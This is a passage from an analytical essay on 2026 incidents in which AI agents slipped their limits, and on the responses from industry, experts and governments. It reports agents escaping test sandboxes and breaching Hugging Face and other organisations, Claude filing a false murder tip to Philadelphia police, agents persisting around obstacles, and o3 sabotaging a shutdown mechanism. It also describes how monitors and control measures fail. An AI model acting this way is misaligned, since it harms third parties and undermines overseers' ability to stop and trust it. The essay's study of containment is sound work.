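In the first days, OpenAI blocked the test from running at all and denied network access to the affected class of research workloads. By 23 July it had shut down the workloads of the model family responsible and locked away the weights, although staff found and stopped one more version on 29 July. In August it announced longer-term changes, some of them still under construction:

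- High-risk code that models write must run in separate virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network control.
- High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another service, and they cannot change their own network boundary.
- Automated monitors read the models' written reasoning in all training and tests that use tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
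- After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on software that ends a test if nobody responds.
- A new protocol will settle who can stop a run and who can approve its restart.
- OpenAI uses its own models to attack its research systems regularly and look for new gaps.
- Training will reward models for stopping safely when a task is impossible, and teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

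OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its newest models. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

The 30-minute rule might have made the most difference in June. On the 27th, staff could let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to continue the test, but the alert was correct. The rule applies default-deny to the responders instead of the agent. It would have helped only if someone had classed the alert as severe.

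OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the monitors would detect an unfamiliar one. When OpenAI reran the test with the system prompt and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Some of this reduction may have come from the prompt alone. Soft guardrails can evidently make attempts much rarer, which matters when the hard limit behind them has an unknown flaw.

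### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic's Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the three had noticed the access before Anthropic told them.

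Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, added a fourth case. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, and Claude had been told this in its instructions, but a configuration error had left the connection open. OpenAI had a flawed boundary, whereas Anthropic had none in these tests and nobody had checked whether it was there.

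The fourth case was from January, but Anthropic found it only in August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, but missed a set of relevant ones. Staff came across these while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no further case as serious as the four.

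A third disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), followed on 9 October. It reported that Claude had overstepped restrictions on real websites and other outside systems, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier intrusions. In most cases, Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. OpenAI had observed the same tendency on its impossible tasks.

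In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, claiming that it might have information. It did so on 18 July, during an exercise in which it invented and performed tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

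CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, so 81 days passed between the tip and the notice. Anthropic may have found the tip some time before it told the police, so detection took at most 81 days.

A simple hard limit for this exercise would have been to let the agent read strangers' websites but not submit forms, which a gate can enforce exactly. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also notified the agencies concerned and began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

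Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another new control, a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call before execution, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier can misjudge an action and so miss attempts that cutting the internet connection would block, but it allows tests that need the live web.

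### Does containment depend on detection?

The incidents with known dates give a rough idea of how long people took to notice.

| What happened | Who noticed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | About 4 days |
| The same intrusion | OpenAI | 11 days |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Anthropic | At most 81 days |
| Unauthorised access in a test in January | Anthropic | About 7 months |

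Hugging Face was the fastest, and it was the only one defending itself against an attack. The laboratories were slower, even though the agents were their own and they held the full records. Even four days is a long time for software that runs through the night. The intrusion at Hugging Face ran over a weekend, and one of its fixes was an alert that reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, Verma (2026) draws a general lesson from that summer. She argues that people cannot contain what they cannot see, and that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

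The second half of the claim is too strong if taken literally. Hard limits are attractive because they work without attention. Microsoft's network boundary blocks an upload whether or not anyone is watching, and a machine with no network connection stays offline even if its owners never read a log.

But this is true only while the limit is intact. Anthropic's staff believed that their tests were offline, and nothing in the tests would have revealed their mistake. Once a boundary has a gap, how long it stays open depends on detection. Verma's argument is therefore best read as a claim about maintaining limits, and the evidence supports that claim. It also suggests a simple precaution, which is to have the test environment try to reach an outside address before each run and not start if it succeeds. This checks the boundary without requiring anyone to understand the agent.

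Detection was not enough at OpenAI either. People saw the warning signs in May and June, but the tests continued because no one was required to act on them.

Better monitors may also get harder to build. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's new alerts rely heavily on reading that reasoning, so the company may have to depend more on its isolation measures over time.

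### Which incidents become public

No agent in these incidents rewrote its own weights or control code, unlike the agents in the laboratory experiments on self-modification. The incidents are evidence that limits fail and that people notice late. They also include autonomous growth, since OpenAI's agents acquired access nobody had authorised. Microsoft's agent came closest to self-modification when it saved a login and a secret it should not have kept, and later acted on a misleading memory.

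The OpenAI case bears on whether a fixed limit can hold a changing system, even though OpenAI rather than the model made the changes. The company had tested its sandbox beforehand, but the research model was still in training. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more frequent as training went on, and that some of these attempts had earned rewards, which reinforced the behavior. The agents that got out in July included some that had trained while the earlier gaps were open. The sandbox test had become outdated, just as a safety test of an earlier model would.

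Disclosed cases are a biased sample of incidents. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure, its first search missed a case, and the affected organisations had noticed nothing. Meta reported a similar incident in the same weeks, according to Axios. Companies that don't keep transcripts, or don't search them, won't find incidents to disclose. The true number of incidents is therefore higher than the published number, but nobody can estimate by how much from these reports.

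The sample is also skewed in a way that makes agents look worse than they usually are. The most serious cases come from tests that asked models to hack, with the customers' safeguards off. Anthropic's first search found three cases in about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which internet access seemed possible, or one in 47,000. An agent that answers a shop's customers is not asked to hack and does not have that access. Its failures are more likely to resemble the deleted inbox, and the people affected by such failures usually don't publish technical reports about them.

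## What experts and governments have asked for, and the doubts

In March 2024 an international group of scientists, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, met in Beijing and proposed a red line against AI systems improving themselves, or one another, unless people explicitly approve the change and assist with it. A year later, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful approval were still unclear.

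In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, for example, the researchers approved the experiment as a whole, but no person approved each change before the system tested it. Whether this crossed the red line depends on whether one approval can cover a long series of changes. A coding agent that saves a note on how to run a project's tests has also improved itself slightly, and few owners would want to approve every note. The red line is easier to apply to new weights and successor models, which change less often and are harder to inspect.

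A gate can enforce approval by refusing to load any model file that a person hasn't signed. Assistance is harder to enforce, because a gate can require a person to carry out a step such as entering a key but can't detect whether that person contributed anything.

### Four minimum safeguards

Clymer and colleagues based their proposals on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. They recommend four safeguards for the companies that build the most advanced models:

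1. The company thoroughly understands how its systems are trained, tested and judged safe, even when agents do that work.
2. It has tools that detect agents grossly misusing computing power, for instance by starting an unauthorised training run.
3. It quickly tells its home government about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research.
4. Its security prevents both people and AI systems from stealing critical software, such as the weights.

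Clymer and colleagues say understanding and detection should be in place by the time agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. They define this as the point where giving up the agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half the company's engineers and researchers. They say disclosure and security against theft should be ready before agents can quickly improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with little computing power and little human help. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They accept that agents may never become able to make such rapid improvements.

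No runtime limit can make people understand what they approve. A gate could block a training run until an engineer signs a description of it, but the engineer might sign without reading it. Clymer and colleagues don't want developers to let AI systems assess the safety evidence unless there is a compelling reason to trust those systems, so under their recommendation a company couldn't simply have another model read the description instead.

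Misuse of computing power is easier to limit. Clymer and colleagues mainly ask for detection, but they list compute limits on experiments among the possible tools. A cap of 500 GPU-hours a week would stop an agent from starting a large training run, but it wouldn't reveal whether the agent was spending its permitted hours on the assigned experiment or on ways to evade its monitors. The safeguard must also withstand agents that try to subvert it, unless there is strong evidence that they are trustworthy. The Self-Healing Harness would not meet this standard, because its designers assume that the agent isn't trying to get around the gate.

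The duty to disclose falls on people. A gate could block further training until an official acknowledges a report, but someone would still have to recognise the risk and write the report.

Hard limits are best suited to stopping an agent from stealing model weights itself. Blocking a machine from sending large files outside also blocks it from sending the weights. The company also needs conventional security against foreign intelligence services and dishonest employees, and Clymer and colleagues expect the strongest version of that security to take years to build.

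They estimated that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. A company that began when the paper appeared would therefore finish after April 2027, and by then agents may already do most of its research and engineering. Claude writes a large share of Anthropic's new code, but that doesn't establish whether agents already do most of the work there, because the definition concerns what a company would lose without its agents.

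### Positions on hard limits

The Future of Life Institute, a research and policy organisation concerned with large-scale risks from AI, makes the most direct case for hard limits. *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), its submission to the US standards agency NIST, asks for deterministic controls outside the model, with AI supervisors only as a supplement. Under its proposals, permissions would cover named actions and expire by default. An agent could not start more helpers than people had authorised in advance, unless a person agreed at that moment. Monitors of higher-risk agents would be able to shut an agent down themselves instead of only raising an alert.

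Mallah argues that a deterministic control "cannot be deceived because it does not reason". He is right that persuasion doesn't work on a spending cap, but a cap can still rely on false information, such as a request that understates the GPU-hours a job will use.

His other main argument is that checking agents one at a time misses what they do as a group. Suppose 50 agents may each read ten customer records a day and post summaries on a shared page. Together they can publish summaries of 500 records a day without any agent exceeding its limit. A cap on the shared page would prevent this.

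Mallah's own example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents started a "religion" and created malware that no designer had intended. Moltbook is weak evidence of spontaneous group behaviour, because people can instruct their agents there and some people have posed as AIs. OpenAI's July incident is better evidence of scale. According to Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate it, 700 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another worked together on the attack on Hugging Face. However, those agents also broke rules individually, so checks on single agents could have caught some of it.

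The peace research institute SIPRI has also called for an international response to the risks of interacting agents. Mallah says there is no validated method for detecting unplanned coordination. Hard limits can still reduce the danger, since a cap on the number of agents or a block on messages between them works even if nobody recognises what the group is doing.

David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, would go further. In a Guardian column, *AI agents could pose a risk to humanity* (2026), he suggests that regulators could require each AI system to have a clear, narrow purpose and demand evidence that it is fit for that purpose. But he considers this insufficient, because many powerful models are open source, as is the software that turns a chatbot into an agent. He prefers enforceable international limits on AI capabilities and development. Three weeks later,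 in Fortune (2026), he called for a global shutdown of advanced AI development, enforced by controlling the advanced chips it needs.

Others want to restrict recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. In 2026, Anthropic warned of its risks and was considering a pause, according to the title of a Future of Life Institute statement of 8 June. In September, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) backed a call by Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, for countries to press companies to immediately limit it until research has made it safe. Four days earlier, three civil-society groups had urged a similar limit in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026).

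These demands apply to companies, which could meet them without any gate on a running agent. For example, a company could agree not to use agents to design its next model. Hard limits could help it keep that promise by denying the agents access to training systems.

Bloomberg's editors are less alarmed. In *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem*, they attribute the recent incidents to human failures, such as OpenAI's decision to supply the tools without restraining the behaviour it had prompted. They recommend tighter controls on unsupervised internet connections and access to credentials, along with outside audits and confidential incident reports. Their position is closer to Mallah's than their tone suggests, because blocking an internet connection and withholding a credential are hard limits. The two differ mainly on whether such limits will still be enough for much more capable agents.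 The incidents support the editors' account of past failures but can't settle that question.

In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody of the technology site Techdirt calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides important issues. The word affects what people try to fix. It suggests that the fault lies in the agent's character and that the remedy is better training, even when a company left a connection open and the remedy is to close it and check it. Moody doesn't dismiss the danger, and his article also covers researchers' calls to slow AI development.

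Expert judgement helps identify what could go wrong before it happens. The paper by Clymer and colleagues also shows that researchers at American, Chinese and other institutions could agree on a list of precautions. It can't show how likely rapid self-improvement is, and the researchers themselves say they are highly uncertain. Agreement among the 20 workshop participants also doesn't show what the wider field thinks, because they were not a random sample and they deliberated together. Tests are needed to find out whether a particular gate works.

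### What laws and official commitments require

Most of the official texts concentrate on requiring people to assess, report on or supervise an agent, rather than requiring technical limits on it.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 with duties that phase in over several years, comes closest to a binding technical requirement. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, must design them so that a person can halt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial. The Act therefore regulates self-modification through assessment and documentation, and doesn't require a mechanism that prevents it. It also largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, the stage at which most experiments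 on self-modifying agents take place.

California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. It does not require any particular limit on a running agent. In March 2026, Ohio was considering a bill that would deny AI systems legal personhood and make developers, manufacturers and owners liable for harm. The liability might encourage companies to install limits, but the bill wouldn't require them.

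At the federal level, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the terms. The closest thing to a technical limit is a promise of protections against unintended system access (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). The accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though the White House is considering giving it legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms as inviting companies to "police yourselves".

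In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could include hard limits on agents, such as a ban on write access to a company's model weights, but they could equally consist of committees and paperwork.

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the Finnish president's office on 21 September, 22 leaders declared that AI must remain under human control. They called for testing before deployment, independent evaluation, shared incident reports and perhaps an international institution. Testing before deployment is poorly suited to an agent that changes itself afterwards.

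The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signed on 9 November, makes a more specific technical commitment. Developers must have fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. This covers work inside the laboratories, where the EU Act largely doesn't apply. But the declaration doesn't say what should trigger a shutdown, and OpenAI's staff could have stopped their tests in June but saw no need to. The agent must also be unable to disable the mechanism. In one set of tests by Palisade Research, which Mallah cites, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.

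The Government of the Netherlands lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, as signatories of the declaration. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a news release from his office on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four "guardrails", which are policy aims rather than software. The one relevant to runtime limits is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

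Burnham was responding to a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, which warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The institute had also found that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months (Woollacott, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, 2026). At five months per doubling, the tasks become more than five times as long in a year, so a standard written for today's agents and agreed a year later would apply to much more capable ones.

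China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. China has not yet announced the details.

| Text | Binding? | Technical limit on a running agent | Duties to assess, report or supervise |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | High-risk systems need a way for a person to halt them | Risk assessment, logs, model evaluation, incident reports |
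| California's frontier AI law | Yes | None prescribed | Published safety framework, incident reports |
| White House accord | No | Protections against unintended system access | Internal controls, independent audits, board oversight |
| Leaders' call, September 2026 | No | None | Tests before deployment, independent evaluation, incident reports |
| Paris Declaration | No | Shutdown mechanisms | Evaluation, disclosure of known risks, early warnings |
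| Manchester Compact | Not yet agreed | A general aim that people can step in | Openness about risks, independent checks |

None of the texts in the table forbids an agent from modifying itself without approval, so the 2024 red line has not become law in any of them.

### Doubts and replies

A common objection is that hard limits make agents less useful. The tests of gates support this, especially for rules that need a judge, which often blocked permitted actions. In reply, Mallah proposes matching the strictness of the controls to what an agent can do. An assistant that only reads internal documents needs far less supervision than a group of agents that can make payments, and human authorisation can be reserved for actions that affect outsiders or can't be undone. This should preserve much of the agents' usefulness, though it helps least where the valuable work can't be undone.

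Competition gives companies a reason to loosen their limits. If one laboratory holds each new model for two weeks of tests and its rival doesn't, the rival gets a head start. Clymer and colleagues expect market pressure to push companies to delegate most of their software research to agents. Mallah would counter this pressure by clarifying that developers and deployers are already liable for harm under existing law, and by setting minimum security requirements for federal purchases. Liability is a weaker deterrent, though, against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth than against harms it can afford to pay for. Krueger wants companies to commit to stopping if the others do, which would remove the disadvantage of going first, but each company would need a way to verify that the others had stopped.

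Whoever runs an open-weights model also controls the software around it and can leave out the gate, even if a rule requires it. In the Paris Declaration, developers acknowledge the risk of people removing a model's safeguards, but their shutdown promise covers only operations they control.

The services that such an agent has to use can still impose limits. A bank can refuse a payment and a cloud provider can cap the number of machines per customer, whatever software the agent runs on. Mallah wants email providers, social networks and financial services to treat swarms of agents as a form of abuse, so that their existing security teams could act on them. Krueger's chip controls would restrict the training of new models, and Brakel wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify an international agreement. None of these measures would stop an agent that runs a small model on a single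 graphics card its owner already has. But many owners want their agents to stay within limits, and a hard limit is useful to them even if other people don't use one.

The last objection is that limits create false confidence. Certificates for individual agents may reassure a company about a group of agents that nobody has tested together. An organisation may also keep the formal power to shut down its agents but be unable to use it in practice, because its staff no longer know how to do the work without them. Mallah responds that companies must keep verifying that human control still works. A company could test whether shutdown is practical by switching off its agents for a working day and seeing whether the staff can manage.
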